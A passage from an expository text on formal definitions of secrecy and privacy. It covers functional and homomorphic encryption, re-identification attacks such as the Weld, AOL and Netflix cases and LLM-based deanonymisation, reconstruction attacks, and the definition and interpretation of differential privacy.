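The theorem holds in only one direction, and it excludes cycles, such as a key encrypted under itself. Symbolic methods typically allowed cycles without discussion, and their rules treat {K}K as being as safe as {0}K. The usual computational definitions don't guarantee this. The symbolic rules also assume that a ciphertext hides the length of its message, which real schemes can do only by padding. Both assumptions were hard to see until Abadi and Rogaway tried to prove that the two views agreed.

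### Keys that reveal only part of a message

In ordinary encryption, whoever has the secret key can read everything. In *functional encryption*, an authority issues restricted keys, each of which reveals only one function of the message. A cloud service might use such a key to find the stored photographs that contain a certain face, while learning nothing else about the others.

Boneh, Sahai and Waters found in *Functional Encryption* that the indistinguishability game does not carry over well to encryption with restricted keys. An adversary may hold some of these keys, and it wins trivially if any of them gives different results for its two chosen messages. The game therefore has to require that every key the adversary holds give the same result for both.

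Suppose a scheme should reveal 2ˣ mod p but keep x secret, where p is a large prime chosen so that each x from 1 to p − 1 gives a different result and x is hard to find from that result. A scheme that publishes x still passes the game. The adversary must submit two messages with the same result, so it can only submit the same message twice and has nothing to tell apart. A simulation-based definition, in the style of semantic security, rejects the scheme because the simulator receives only 2ˣ mod p and would have to find x, which is hard.

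But the simulation definition is too strong. Boneh and colleagues showed that no scheme can meet it unless the simulator controls an idealized hash function. This holds even for identity-based encryption, where a key opens only the messages addressed to one name. Suppose keys are 1,000 bits long and the adversary receives encryptions of 1,128 random bits before it asks for the key. The simulator must produce the ciphertexts without knowing those bits. It then learns them and must produce a key that decrypts the ciphertexts correctly. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ keys, so fixed ciphertexts can decrypt to at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹¹²⁸ possible strings, and the simulator almost always fails. Shannon had used the same counting argument to show that perfect secrecy needs long keys.

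The simulation definition becomes achievable if the simulator may choose the hash function's answers. For schemes that openly show who may decrypt each message, a small modification is then enough for any scheme that passes the game to meet the simulation definition. The two definitions are still not equivalent in general, and De Caro and Iovino, who proposed another one, described the search for a better definition as still open.

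### Decrypted results that reveal the key

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted result. These schemes add a small random error to each message for security, and exact schemes remove it during decryption. A scheme called CKKS leaves the error in, because data such as measurements contain errors anyway, and this makes the scheme much faster.

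CKKS meets the indistinguishability definition. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, nevertheless recovered its secret key using only the inputs, the ciphertexts and the decrypted results. In a much simplified version of the scheme, all arithmetic is modulo 97 and the secret key is 12. To encrypt 40, the sender picks a random number, say 5, and an error, say 1. The ciphertext is 5 together with 40 + 1 − 5 × 12, which is 78. The receiver adds 5 × 12 back and gets 41. Anyone who sees the ciphertext and the 41 can subtract 78 from 41 to get 60, then divide by 5 to find the key. An exact scheme would have output 40, and the same calculation would have given 70 instead of 12. An attacker could still find the key in this small example by trying a few errors, but real keys consist of a great many numbers, each hidden by its own error, so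 there are too many combinations to try.

The attack took seconds and worked on all the main open-source libraries that implemented CKKS, often after ordinary calculations such as a mean or a variance. Li and Micciancio gave the example of hospitals that upload encrypted records to a cloud service, which sends investigators the decrypted answers to approved queries. One answer might be enough to expose every hospital's records.

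To fix this, they proposed a new game in which the adversary also sees decrypted results. The new game is equivalent to the old one for exact schemes, because an adversary who knows the inputs and the calculation can work out the result itself. It is strictly stronger for approximate schemes. They showed that, for every number k, some approximate scheme is secure when the adversary sees k results and completely insecure when it sees one more.

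Which applications the attack threatens in practice depends on who sees the results. Cheon, Hong and Kim's *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (2020) replied to an early version of the attack, discussing which applications it affects and how the libraries had responded. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, published by the developers of another library, describes the old definition as possibly too weak for "some special practical applications". *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, by Li, Micciancio and colleagues, showed how to strengthen schemes that meet only the old definition by using differential privacy to limit what the results reveal. The abstract of a Black Alps conference talk, *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), describes all mainstream schemes of this family as vulnerable, including those meant to be exact.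 That would not contradict Li and Micciancio's equivalence, which assumes that decryption has only a negligible probability of error.

The theorem of Micali and colleagues still holds for CKKS. Its proofs never use the decryption algorithm, so they apply even though CKKS decrypts to approximate results, and CKKS meets all three of the 1980s definitions. The agreement among these definitions is good evidence that secrecy against an eavesdropper who sees only ciphertexts does not depend much on how one phrases it. Whether real eavesdroppers see only ciphertexts depends on what hospitals and cloud services do with the decrypted results.

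## Anonymised data and the attacks on it from 1977

A hospital can encrypt its records so that outsiders learn nothing from them. But if it wants researchers to learn which treatments work, it has to publish something they can read, and any reader might use it to find out about a particular patient. A published table has no key to separate intended readers from eavesdroppers, so an intended reader can also be an eavesdropper.

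In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. Semantic security, published five years later, has the same form, with a ciphertext in place of the database. In 1978 a subcommittee of the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, with Dalenius as an ex officio member, recommended his related definition of disclosure, under which a statistic discloses something if it lets people work out someone's data more accurately than they otherwise could.

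Decades later Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, turned Dalenius's aim into a formal definition and proved that no useful database can meet it, because of what else the adversary may already know. In the meantime, statistics offices relied on methods that made it harder to recognize people in their data.

### Names, cells and swaps

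The basic method of anonymising data was to remove names, addresses and identity numbers. As late as 2009, the *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues) defined an anonymised record as one "from which direct identifiers have been removed".

Offices also altered the remaining data. *Coarsening* replaces a date of birth with a year, or a five-digit postal code with its first three digits. *Suppression* leaves out rare values, or the cells of a table that describe very few people. *Swapping* exchanges values between records. For example, an office might exchange the locations of two households of the same size in neighbouring districts. This keeps many of the totals right, but anyone who looks up a particular household may find another one's data. According to *Data swapping variations on a theme by Dalenius and Reiss*, Dalenius and Steven Reiss first proposed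 swapping in 1978.

Statisticians still use these methods, and Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) published a second edition of their *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*. In sdcTools' *Microdata*, a guide to protecting individual records, a statistical office assesses the risk of disclosure, chooses and applies a method, then assesses the risk and the usefulness of the data again. The result depends on how well the office can foresee what an outsider might know or try.

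Outsiders soon found ways around simple rules. Suppose a hospital gives exact counts but refuses to answer whenever fewer than five patients match. An adversary wants to know whether a certain man from Cambridge, born on 31 July 1945, has cancer. He asks how many cancer patients come from Cambridge and is told 40. He then asks for the same count without men born on that date and is told 39. Neither answer breaks the rule, but the difference shows that a man from Cambridge with that birth date has cancer. In 1979 Dorothy Denning and two colleagues published a general method of this kind, which they called the tracker.

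### The governor's hospital records

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts, gave researchers a copy of its data on about 135,000 employees and family members and sold another copy to industry. People believed the data were anonymous. The records contained no names, but they included each patient's ZIP code (the US postal code), date of birth and sex, along with diagnoses and medications.

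Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list of the city of Cambridge, which gave the same three attributes with names and addresses. William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, lived there. As Sweeney (2002) reported in *k-anonymity*, six people on the list had his date of birth, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code, so she could link him to his medical record. Attaching a name to a record after the names have been removed from the data is called *re-identification*.

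Sweeney estimated from 1990 census figures that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population. Later estimates have been as low as 63 per cent. Either figure is plausible, because two sexes, 365 birthdays and 80 birth years make about 58,000 combinations, while a ZIP code might have 8,000 residents. Most residents will not share a combination with anyone else in their ZIP code.

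A single match on the voter list does not strictly prove that a record belongs to that voter, because an unregistered resident could have the same birth date, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney later used the same attributes to re-identify volunteers in a genome project. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* responded that her work was important but should not count as an indictment of de-identification. The attack fails if the publisher coarsens the three attributes enough, and Sweeney proposed a rule for doing that.

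### k-anonymity and its successors

Under Sweeney's rule, the publisher lists the columns that outsiders might also find elsewhere, such as ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Dalenius had called such a set a *quasi-identifier*. A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of values that appears in those columns appears in at least k rows. With k = 5, anyone on a voter list who matches one row on those columns also matches at least four others.

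But all the candidates may have the same illness. In Sweeney's own example of a 2-anonymous table, the two black women born in 1965 in ZIP codes beginning with 0213 both have hypertension. Anyone who knows such a woman, and knows that she is in the table, learns her diagnosis without finding out which row is hers.

In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed *l-diversity* to prevent this. Each group of rows that share a quasi-identifier must contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive attribute, or in the simplest version, l different diagnoses. But a group can still reveal information if its diagnoses are all similar, or if one that is rare in the population is common in the group. In 2007 Ninghui Li and colleagues proposed *t-closeness*, which requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. The distance measure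 can treat similar diagnoses as close together.

The table below shows what a neighbour can infer about a man who is in a group of four rows.

| Rule the table satisfies | Diagnoses in his group | What the neighbour can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| 4-anonymity | Stomach cancer in all four rows | He has stomach cancer |
| The same, with 3-diversity | Stomach cancer twice, gastric ulcer, gastritis | He has a stomach disease, probably cancer |
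| The same, with t-closeness for a small t | Asthma, fracture, influenza, ulcer, much like the whole hospital | Little from the group alone, but if the neighbour knows the date he was admitted and the table includes it, she can pick out his row |

Each rule closed the gap left by the previous one. t-closeness also removes much of the reason for publishing the data. If t is zero, every group has the same mix of diagnoses, so researchers cannot learn from the table whether older patients are more likely to have cancer.

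These rules are conditions on a table, which anyone can check by counting rows. They do not define what the adversary can do or what counts as a win. They only partly describe what the adversary knows, through a list of columns that outsiders might know, and Sweeney assumed that the publisher would get this list right. l-diversity went a little further, because an adversary facing l equally common diagnoses needs l − 1 more facts to rule out all but one, but it does not specify which facts the adversary has. Sweeney acknowledged that the publisher could not consider every possible attack in advance, so her work sought "to primarily protect against known attacks". She described several attacks on k-anonymous tables herself, including one that combines two tables made from the same data.

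A condition on the finished table also doesn't account for how the publisher made it. If the method coarsens values only as much as the rule demands, someone who knows the method can infer something about the original values from where the coarsening stopped. A 2021 paper by Aloni Cohen, listed in OpenDP's *CS208 annotated bibliography*, covers attacks of this kind, called downcoding. Cohen also re-identified students in data from the online-course provider EdX.

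### Search logs and film ratings

In August 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches that some 650,000 people had made over three months, with a number in place of each user name. Within days, reporters from the *New York Times* had traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town, houses sold in her neighbourhood and people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but people had already copied it.

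Two months later Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use, with dates but no names. Netflix told contestants that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data, because it had published only a sample and altered some of the entries.

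Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an adversary would need to know about a Netflix subscriber to find that person's record. Their algorithm scores every record by how well it fits the ratings and dates the adversary knows, giving more weight to obscure films. It accepts the best match only if its score is well ahead of the second best. Otherwise it reports that the subscriber is not in the data. This check is needed because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight.

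| What the adversary knows | Share of records it can identify |
|---|---|
| Two ratings, with dates accurate to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two of which may be wrong, with dates accurate to within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight films outside the 500 most rated, with two ratings possibly wrong and no dates | 84% |

So few ratings are enough because hardly any two people have rated the same films in the same way. Suppose a stranger's record has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing with each rating the adversary knows. The chance that it agrees with eight is one in 100 million, so among 480,189 records the adversary can expect about 0.005 false matches. If Netflix had published ten times as many records, the adversary would have needed only one more rating. Small alterations to the data give little protection, because the algorithm tolerates errors. In any case, when Narayanan and Shmatikov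 compared two acquaintances' published records with their real ones, they found that only 1 of 306 ratings differed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other.

They then looked for real people, using public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). To respect the site's terms of service, they tried only a few dozen users. They found two convincing matches, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runners-up. They had no independent way to confirm the matches, and said the test did not show what share of IMDb users an adversary could find. One of the matched records included strong opinions about political documentaries that the user had not rated in public. According to OpenDP, Netflix cancelled a second contest after a lawsuit.

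k-anonymity could not have saved the Netflix data. The publisher would have had to decide which columns outsiders might know, but each film is a column, and a colleague might mention any of them over lunch. Making every record identical to several others across thousands of films would have erased the differences in taste that the contest was about.

### Re-identification by language models

The Netflix attack needed data in rows and columns. Most of what people write under pseudonyms is ordinary text, and until recently someone had to read it to work out who wrote it. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could do this. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links, names and other direct identifiers,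 and gave a model a description of each user. It correctly named 226, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. This cost between $1 and $4 per person.

Lermen and colleagues cautioned that these users were much easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. A better test used partly redacted interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published. The model named 11 scientists from 33 of these interviews, and 9 names appeared to be correct, although the researchers had to judge this by hand. An earlier researcher had identified 6 of 24.

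They also compared language models with a version of the Netflix attack at finding LinkedIn users' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When 99 per cent of the answers had to be right, the older method found 0.1 per cent of the accounts and the language models found 45 per cent. In a harder test, the models had to match people's comments in one film forum with their comments in others, using only the films those people had reviewed. Under the same requirement, they found only 2.8 per cent. People who had discussed more films in both places were easier to find. When 90 per cent of the answers had to be right, the models found 3 per cent of people with one film in common and 48 per cent of those with ten or more.

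Sweeney's rule can't be applied to forum posts, because they have no columns to coarsen. Lermen and colleagues noted that the models rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. Pseudonyms had protected people mainly because such investigators were expensive.

### One person in a pool of DNA

A publisher might hope to avoid all this by releasing only totals and averages. Geneticists studying the causes of diseases often published only how common each genetic variant was among the patients as a group, rather than each patient's DNA.

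Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that someone who has a person's DNA profile can use the frequencies of genetic variants in a group to tell whether that person was in it. They measured whether, at each point in the genome where people commonly differ, the person's value was closer to the frequency in the group or in a similar reference population. Taking part pulls the group's frequency slightly towards the person's value, so a participant is on average a little closer to the group.

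At any single point this pull is far too small to notice. In a group of 100 people it might average 0.003, while chance differences between the group and the population are around 0.035. But averaging over 50,000 independent points shrinks the chance differences to about 0.00016, and the pull is then 19 times larger. (Neighbouring points in the genome are not fully independent, so the real gain is smaller.)

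Homer and colleagues tested the method on DNA they had mixed themselves, including pools of 41 and 47 people and larger mixtures in which some people had contributed only about 0.2 per cent of the DNA. In all the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified everyone present, with no false positives. Using 50,000 points worked as well as all 504,605.

The adversary needs the target's DNA profile and a reference population with similar ancestry, which limits who can carry out the attack. But if everyone in the group has the same disease, showing that someone took part also reveals their diagnosis. Homer and colleagues concluded that publishing only summary data does not completely hide who took part. The US National Institutes of Health soon removed such data from open access.

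### Rebuilding a database from approximate counts

Five years earlier, in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) had proved a much more general result about *reconstruction attacks*, which rebuild individual records from published statistics, in this case totals.

Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. The adversary may choose any subset of the people, for instance by name, and ask how many of them have a 1. The publisher answers every question but may distort each answer however it likes, by up to E. The adversary then looks for any list of n bits whose counts are also within E of every answer. At least one such list exists, because the true data fit. Any list that fits can be proved to differ from the true data in at most 4E places.

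To prove it, consider the people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit in the adversary's list is 0. They form a subset, so the publisher has answered a question about it. The true count for this subset is its full size, and the count in the adversary's list is zero. Both are within E of the same answer, so they are at most 2E apart, and the subset has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to the people whose true bit is 0 but whose bit in the list is 1, so the list has at most 4E errors in total.

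With 1,000 people and answers that are off by at most 10, the adversary gets at least 960 of the bits right. To keep most of the bits secret, the publisher would need an error that grows in proportion to the number of people, which would make the counts nearly useless.

This attack needs an answer for every subset, and 1,000 people have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient version, in which the adversary asks about roughly n(log n)² subsets chosen at random. The adversary then uses linear programming to find n numbers between 0 and 1 whose sums over those subsets fit all the answers, and rounds each number to 0 or 1. If the error in the answers is well below √n, the share of bits this gets wrong shrinks towards zero as n grows.

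The square root arises because mistakes cancel. Suppose n is a million and a candidate list is wrong about 100,000 people, half of them in each direction. In a random subset, the mistakes in one direction mostly offset those in the other, and the candidate's count typically differs from the true one by about half of √100,000, or 158. If the publisher's error is at most 20, both counts can fit the same answer only if they are within 40 of each other, so one random question rules out this candidate about four times in five. With enough questions, the adversary can rule out every candidate with that many mistakes.

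The earlier attacks in this section each defeated a particular release or rule, but Dinur and Nissim's attack defeats any method, existing or future, that answers that many questions accurately enough, whether the publisher rounds, swaps or adds random noise. It also works in practice. In 2018 Cohen and Nissim used linear programming to attack Diffix, a commercial system that added noise to its answers, and the US Census Bureau tried a reconstruction on its own published tables from the 2010 census.

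A publisher can avoid the theorem's consequences by answering fewer questions or adding more error. An error of about √n is often tolerable, because statisticians who work with samples already accept uncertainty of that size. If half of a large population has some trait, the number of people with it in a random sample of a million varies by about 500 from one sample to the next, which is half the square root of a million.

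## Differential privacy is defined, 2006

Dinur and Nissim's theorem let publishers work out how much error they needed against one kind of attack, but it did not define a safe release. Dalenius's aim was the natural candidate for a definition, but Dwork (2006) explained in *Differential Privacy* why no useful release can achieve it.

### Why Dalenius's aim is out of reach

A published statistic has no key, so the adversary learns whatever the analyst learns from it and can combine that with facts from elsewhere.

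In Dwork's example, a woman's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. The adversary already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The adversary learns little from that fact alone, but can work out her height from it once the average is published. This works whether or not her record is in the database.

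The general proof, which Dwork found with Naor, treats the useful part of any release as the key to a one-time pad. Suppose a hospital is about to announce whether a new drug works, and everyone thinks the odds are even. Someone who has seen the data tells the adversary, "Alice has diabetes if and only if the drug works." Because the odds are even, the adversary learns nothing about Alice from this until the announcement, which reveals whether she has diabetes.

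Real answers are rarely as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the proof uses an *extractor*, an algorithm that turns a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one that is almost uniformly random. The informant applies it to the answers the release will contain and uses the result as a pad, XORing it with the secret. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent the attack, because a *fuzzy extractor* recovers the same pad from any answers close enough to the true ones. Limiting the adversary's computing power does not help either, since the attack takes little computation once the informant has found a secret to pass on. Encryption is immune because even someone who knows the message cannot predict the ciphertext, and so cannot build a pad from it.

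Dwork and Naor conceded in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that their adversary was "arguably contrived". Few adversaries have an informant who has read the data. But a definition meant to hold against every adversary has to cover this one. Since the pad consists of whatever made the release informative, only uninformative releases meet Dalenius's aim.

### A limit on what one record can change

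Dwork and Frank McSherry therefore changed the publisher's promise. The publisher now promises Terry Gross only that any consequence of the release is almost as likely without her record as with it, not that nobody will learn her height.

A randomized procedure K satisfies *ε-differential privacy* if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

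Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

The number ε is the *privacy-loss parameter*. Either dataset can be D₁, so the bound holds in both directions. Suppose S is the set of outputs that would lead an insurer to refuse Terry Gross. If ε is 0.1 and the chance of such an output is 10 per cent without her record, it is between about 9 and 11 per cent with it.

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) gave the definition in March under the name ε-indistinguishability, and the name "differential privacy" followed in July. The two versions define neighbouring datasets differently, which still causes confusion. In the March version, neighbours differ in the value of one record, while in the July version one dataset contains an extra record. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε in the July sense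 is a guarantee of 2ε in the March sense.

The definition places no limit on the adversary's computing power or prior knowledge. Unlike k-anonymity, it is a condition on the procedure, so nobody can check it by inspecting a finished table. It also rules out exact answers. The hospital in the earlier example gave an exact count, which was 40 with the man's record and 39 without it. The probability of answering 40 was therefore 1 with his record and 0 without it, which makes the ratio infinite. The publisher has to use randomness, as the sender does in semantically secure encryption.

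Two features would look strange to a cryptographer. One is that ε cannot be negligible. Any dataset of n people can be turned into any other by changing at most n records, one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε. With a million people and an ε of one in a billion, the total factor is at most 1.001, so the output would look almost the same for a healthy population as for one in which everybody was ill. This is the hybrid argument again, and it implies that useful statistics need an ε of at least about 1/n.

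The definition compares probabilities by their ratio, although cryptographers usually look at the difference. Dwork and colleagues gave an example of what would go wrong with differences. A publisher picks one of 1,000 people at random and prints that person's whole record. Changing Bob's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 0.001, so a rule that limited the difference to 0.001 would allow this procedure, even though it always exposes somebody. The ratio rule forbids it, because the probability of printing a record that shows Bob has diabetes is 0.001 if he does and zero if he does not.

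### Two coins

In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a survey method that meets the definition. He designed the method, called *randomized response*, for asking embarrassing questions. In a common version, the respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability ¾, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the corresponding ratio for saying "no" is also 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

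Suppose the interviewer initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the respondent's true answer was "yes". By Bayes' theorem, hearing "yes" multiplies the odds by at most 3, from 1 to 99 up to 3 to 99, which raises the chance to at most 3/102, or about 2.9 per cent. An interviewer who started at 50 per cent could reach 75 per cent.

The survey can still estimate the share p of the population who would truthfully say "yes", because the share who do say it should be about ¼ + p/2. If 3,000 of 10,000 people say "yes", p is about 10 per cent, or 1,000 of those surveyed. The coins typically add an error of 87 people to that estimate.

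Respondents do not have to trust the interviewer, because they randomize their answers before giving them. If they are willing to trust a publisher with their true answers, the publisher can release much more accurate statistics with the same ε.

### Noise in proportion to one person's influence

Dwork and colleagues defined the *sensitivity* of a question, written Δ, as the most its true answer can change when one record changes. For "How many patients have cancer?", Δ is 1. For total salaries, Δ is the largest possible salary, so the publisher has to set a cap on salaries.

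The publisher computes the true answer f(D) and adds random noise from the *Laplace distribution*, in which the probability density of an error y is proportional to e^(−|y|/λ). Small errors are the most common, and λ sets the scale. The claim is that λ = Δ/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy. The proof takes three steps:

1. The density of publishing the number t is proportional to e^(−|t − f(D)|/λ). For neighbouring datasets, the ratio of the densities is therefore e raised to the power (|t − f(D₂)| − |t − f(D₁)|)/λ.
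2. The distances from t to two points cannot differ by more than the distance between the points, which is at most Δ. So the ratio is at most e^(Δ/λ), which is e^ε.
3. This holds for every t, so adding up over any set S of outputs gives the definition.

(Both 2006 papers contain a slip here. The March paper calls λ the standard deviation, which is really √2 times λ, and the July paper prints Δ/ε upside down.)

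For the hospital's count with ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, and the published answer falls as follows.

| Published answer | Probability with the man's record (true count 40) | Without it (true count 39) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 or less | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Between 38 and 42 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| 42 or more | 0.18 | 0.11 | 1.65 |

No ratio can exceed e^0.5, which is 1.65, or fall below its reciprocal, 0.61.

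The noise does not grow with the dataset. In the survey of 10,000 people, a trusted publisher using the same ε as the coins would typically be off by 1.3 people, compared with 87 for the coins. In a country of 100 million, the publisher's typical error would still be 1.3. Answering more questions weakens the guarantee by an amount given by the theorems on repeated use.

A table that sorts people into 10,000 cells contains 10,000 answers, but its sensitivity is only 1, because adding one person changes one cell by 1. Earlier methods added noise that grew with the square root of the number of cells, which is about 100 times as much for this table. Dwork wrote that this example, which Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith noticed first, was pivotal in convincing her that the approach could work. The rule also covers questions that are not counts, such as the fewest links that would have to fail to split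 a network in two. Changing one link changes that number by at most 1.

But the publisher has to know the question. Statisticians had told Dwork and colleagues that they strongly preferred a single noisy table that anyone could analyse later. A publisher can design such a release for any one question, but Dwork and colleagues proved that no single release can answer most questions of a certain kind unless the number of people grows exponentially with the number of attributes. One example is how many people have an odd number of the attributes on a given list, where the list may differ from person to person. With 100 yes-or-no attributes and an ε of 1, the bound on the number of people is in the tens of millions. A publisher who waits for the question can answer any one of these questions with an error of about 1/ε.

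### A small chance of failure

Earlier work had used noise from the normal distribution, the bell curve, which does not quite meet the definition. Suppose the noise has a variance of 100 and the true count is either 40 or 39. An answer of 50 is about 1.1 times as likely if the count is 40 as if it is 39. For an answer of 140, the ratio is about 2.7, and it keeps growing for larger answers. Errors that large almost never happen, but the definition limits the ratio for every possible output.

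Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, therefore added a second parameter:

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

Cryptographers call this *approximate* or (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The paper's main purpose was to let participants generate the noise jointly, so they would not have to trust a central publisher.

The new definition protects privacy only if δ is small enough. A procedure that prints the record of one person chosen at random from n satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so a δ that large is useless. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, showed that the definition still gives a meaningful guarantee if δ is below about ε²/n. For a million people and an ε of 0.1, that is one in 100 million.

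### The guarantee as a limit on statistical tests

Differential privacy limits how well an adversary can test a hypothesis about one person. A test has a *level*, the probability of a false alarm, and a *power*, the probability of detecting what it tests for when it is present. Wasserman and Zhou (2008) proved in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* that if a release satisfies ε-differential privacy, any test of whether Bob's record has one value or another has a power of at most e^ε times its level. If ε is 0.1 and the adversary accepts false alarms 5 per cent of the time, its power is at most 5.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if it ignored the data. At the same false-alarm rate, the limit with the two coins is 15 per cent.

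For an adversary who knows every other record, this is equivalent to the original definition. A test is a set S of outputs on which the adversary rejects one dataset in favour of its neighbour. Its level is the probability of S under the first dataset, and its power is the probability of S under the second. Limiting every test is therefore the same as limiting every S, as the original definition does. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) proposes, as an axiom, that any definition of differential privacy should rest on hypothesis testing.

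Requiring only that power be close to level is too weak. Kasiviswanathan and Smith pointed out that the procedure that prints a random record would pass, since with 1,000 people an adversary's power exceeds level by at most 0.1 percentage points. But an adversary who accuses Bob only when his record appears never raises a false alarm, and catches him one time in a thousand when he is in the data. The ratio rule excludes this procedure because it caps power at e^ε times the level, which here is zero.

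### The guarantee as a limit on changed beliefs

Participants are more likely to ask what someone will believe about them afterwards. The March paper considered an adversary who already knows every record except Bob's. Dwork and colleagues proved that their definition is equivalent to requiring that seeing the release changes the probability this adversary gives to any statement about Bob by a factor of at most e^ε. They also gave a version with a simulator, which must reproduce the output's probabilities without Bob's record. It can do so by making up a record for him and running the publisher's procedure, much as the simulator for semantic security encrypts a string of ones.

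An adversary who knows less beforehand can learn more from published data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith imagined a health insurer that knows nothing about the link between smoking and lung disease until it reads a study, and then raises the premiums of all smokers, including Alice. The insurer's beliefs about Alice have changed a great deal, and she is worse off, however carefully the publisher protected the records.

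The insurer would have raised Alice's premium even if she had refused to take part in the study. Critics can fairly object that differential privacy therefore does not protect her from the harm she cares about. But preventing that harm would have required not publishing the finding, and the purpose of the study was to find such links. Whether insurers may charge smokers more is a question for legislators.

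Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compared what the adversary would believe *after* the release if the publisher used Bob's record with what the adversary would believe if the publisher replaced it with a blank. Whatever the adversary believed beforehand, ε-differential privacy ensures that the probability the adversary assigns to any statement differs by at most e^ε − 1 between the two cases, which is about 0.105 for an ε of 0.1.

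The converse also holds, with some loss. Suppose the adversary considers two neighbouring datasets equally likely. If the publisher blanks out the one record in which they differ, the output is equally likely under both, so the adversary's odds stay even. If using the record can move those odds no further than 55 to 45, then the output is at most 55/45, or about 1.22, times as likely under one dataset as under the other.

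These versions are weaker evidence for the definition than the agreement between the three definitions of encryption, because the researchers produced them by restating differential privacy. But they show that one inequality can be used to answer both a statistician's question and a participant's.

### Records that give each other away

The definition treats removing Bob's record as removing his influence. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected in 2011 that other people's records may also contain information about him.

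Suppose a town publishes the number of people with flu, with ε = 0.5, and Bob lives in a household of ten. The adversary knows that 40 people outside the household have flu, and that either everyone inside it has flu or nobody does. The true count is then 50 or 40. If it is 50, the published answer is 50 or more half the time, and if it is 40, only 0.3 per cent of the time. An adversary who began with even odds and sees such an answer should be 99.3 per cent sure that Bob has flu. The ratio of the two probabilities is e⁵, or 148, although the definition allows only 1.65 for a single record. Wasserman and Zhou's limit on tests does not apply, because their theorem assumes independent records.

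Kasiviswanathan and Smith's guarantee still holds here, but it does little to help Bob. Without his record the count would have been 49 or 40, and the adversary would still have been 98.9 per cent sure. The defence is less convincing here than in the smoking example, because the adversary has learned about one household rather than people in general.

In the talk abstract *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Machanavajjhala concluded that methods like differential privacy, which make no assumptions about how the data arose, cannot provide both privacy and usefulness. "Privacy" here means a limit on what anyone can infer about Bob, which is close to what Dalenius wanted. Kasiviswanathan and Smith cited Kifer and Machanavajjhala's theorem and Dwork and Naor's as reasons to compare beliefs after the release with each other, rather than with beliefs before it.

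A publisher who knows which records belong together can protect the group. Dwork had noted that for c people the factor grows to at most e^(εc), so dividing ε by ten gives a household of ten the protection that one person had, but requires ten times the noise. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, proposed a variant called dependent differential privacy for such data. These repairs require the publisher to know or assume how the records are related, which the original definition did not require.

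### How large ε may be

Dwork and colleagues called ε "a parameter chosen by policy", and the definition gives no reason to prefer one value over another. The table shows how the choice affects a single count. The third column assumes that only the person's own record is relevant to the question.

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to | Typical error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
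| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 14 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 2.9% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 0.1 |

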